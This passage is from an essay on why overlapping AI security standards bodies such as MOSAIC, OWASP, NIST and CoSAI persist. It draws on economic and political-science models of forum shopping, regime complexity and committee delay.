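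MOSAIC is far from this. It doesn't assign subjects, its members stay independent, and most of their guidance is free. The danger would grow if it came closer to van der Veer's best case. "One voice" from NIST, OWASP and CoSAI would strongly influence buyers, and a small group with a better idea might struggle to be heard. There is already some rivalry over who hosts the coordination. Van der Veer asked the board to speed up the repository because he didn't want any of the other organisations to start an alternative, and called this OWASP's "window of opportunity".

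Rutkowski also argues that rival standards serve users well. Each body's members have their own needs and ways of working, so it produces a standard that suits them, and the market can choose among the results. Modern software makes the choice easier, since a cloud service can switch from code that follows one standard to code that follows another.

This works when a user can choose alone. A security manager who finds the OWASP Top 10 too short can use ATLAS without anyone else changing anything. It works much less well for the credentials that agents show to other companies, because both sides need the same format. Telephone networks have the same problem, so Rutkowski's favourite example of a successful standards body fits his argument a little awkwardly. It is 3GPP, the partnership behind modern mobile standards, whose members combined their efforts in one place.

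His third argument is that formal liaison between standards bodies is "generally wasteful, if not counterproductive". Annual presentations are out of date by the time anyone hears them, so he wants the bodies to put their working drafts online, where anyone can see at any time what others are doing. Paywalls also hinder coordination, because a committee can't properly review a text that its members haven't bought, and may decide not to cite it. Rutkowski says some European standards cost more than 13 dollars a page.

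Organisations need access to each other's work before they can coordinate. Outsiders who want to compare prEN 18282 with ETSI's free standard have to pay to read prEN 18282's detailed measures. But free access isn't enough. CoSAI didn't cite the Cloud Security Alliance's paper on agent identity, although it was free online. Someone also has to be responsible for looking for related work. A liaison officer does this when the system works, but Zenity says nobody in the field is doing it.

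The two sides agree more than they appear to, since both favour open collaboration. Rutkowski wants a group open to every kind of standards body, with public drafts and machine-readable texts that software can compare. MOSAIC's founders chose open membership and a public repository. They disagree mainly about the goal. MOSAIC aims to reduce duplicate work, while Rutkowski thinks some duplication is healthy.

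Faveri and colleagues describe the same choice as it faces the people writing the rules. Writing something new may improve on the existing texts but makes the field more confusing, while copying an existing text keeps things simple but makes its mistakes harder to remove.

### Why separate bodies persist

Economists and political scientists have studied why organisations with overlapping work seldom merge, even when everyone complains.

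In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a company that wants people to adopt its technology. Users can't judge its quality, so they rely on a standards body's endorsement. A strict body's endorsement is more convincing, but it is harder to get and may require concessions. The company therefore picks the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade users.

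In a simplified example with made-up numbers, users will adopt a technology if they think it is at least 60 per cent likely to be good. A friendly body and a strict one both approve every good proposal, but the friendly body also approves half of the bad ones, while the strict body approves a tenth of them.

| Users' initial belief that it is good | After friendly approval | After strict approval |
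|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 46 per cent | 81 per cent |

The company with the more promising technology needs only the friendly body, where its chance of approval is 75 per cent, compared with 55 per cent at the strict one. The company with the less promising technology has to face the strict body, because the friendly body's approval wouldn't persuade anyone. Both kinds of body will therefore have customers and are likely to persist. *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), by Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, later examined the rules of several dozen standards bodies. As the model predicts, the bodies friendlier to companies asked them for fewer concessions.

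The model fits some of what has happened in AI. MCP was already popular when Anthropic gave it to a foundation, and the maintainers kept their way of making decisions. NVIDIA's alliance was new and looked like NVIDIA's own project, so NVIDIA had more to gain by handing it to a neutral host. But the model is about companies with a technology to promote, so it explains the public bodies less well. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 because the European Commission asked them to, not because a sponsor compared standards bodies and chose them.

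Political scientists find similar behaviour among states. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), describe how governments facing several overlapping institutions take each issue to the one most likely to favour them, or use one institution to weaken another's rules. Complexity can also favour whoever has enough experts to follow every institution. In AI security, this would give Google and Microsoft, which each take part in ten of the initiatives Zenity counted, an advantage over a start-up that can spare one engineer for one meeting a month. Rutkowski's argument about user choice leaves out this drawback of duplication.

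Some scholars defend overlap. Robert Keohane and David Victor argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that loosely connected institutions can adapt better than a single one when countries want different things and nobody knows which policies will work. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied similar reasoning to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought a well-designed central body could do a lot of good, but getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. The reasoning in both papers suggests that China and the West will keep separate standards for chatbots, where their aims differ, and that forcing them into one committee would produce very little.

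Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) explains why even a willing committee can be slow. Every member gains from having a standard, but gains more if the standard uses that member's technology, so members hold out for a better deal. The more money depends on the result, the longer they hold out. Simcoe tested this on the IETF, which slowed down between 1993 and 2003 as the internet became commercial. Standards took longer when more of the participants came from companies. The IETF's informational documents, which have less effect on sales, showed no such pattern.

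If Simcoe is right, merging the AI security groups would bring more competing interests into each negotiation, and each document would take longer to finish. Separate groups finish sooner but leave their differences to be resolved later, when they may be harder to fix. MOSAIC should find it easy to agree on a map of initiatives, because no company would lose money over it. Agreeing on how agents prove their identity should be much harder, because companies already have products to sell in that area.

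Agreeing on whether every jailbreak counts as prompt injection would be a good first test of coordination. Little money depends on the answer, and agreement would make three catalogues easier to use together. NIST and OWASP could already discuss the question in MOSAIC, but they would have to invite MITRE.
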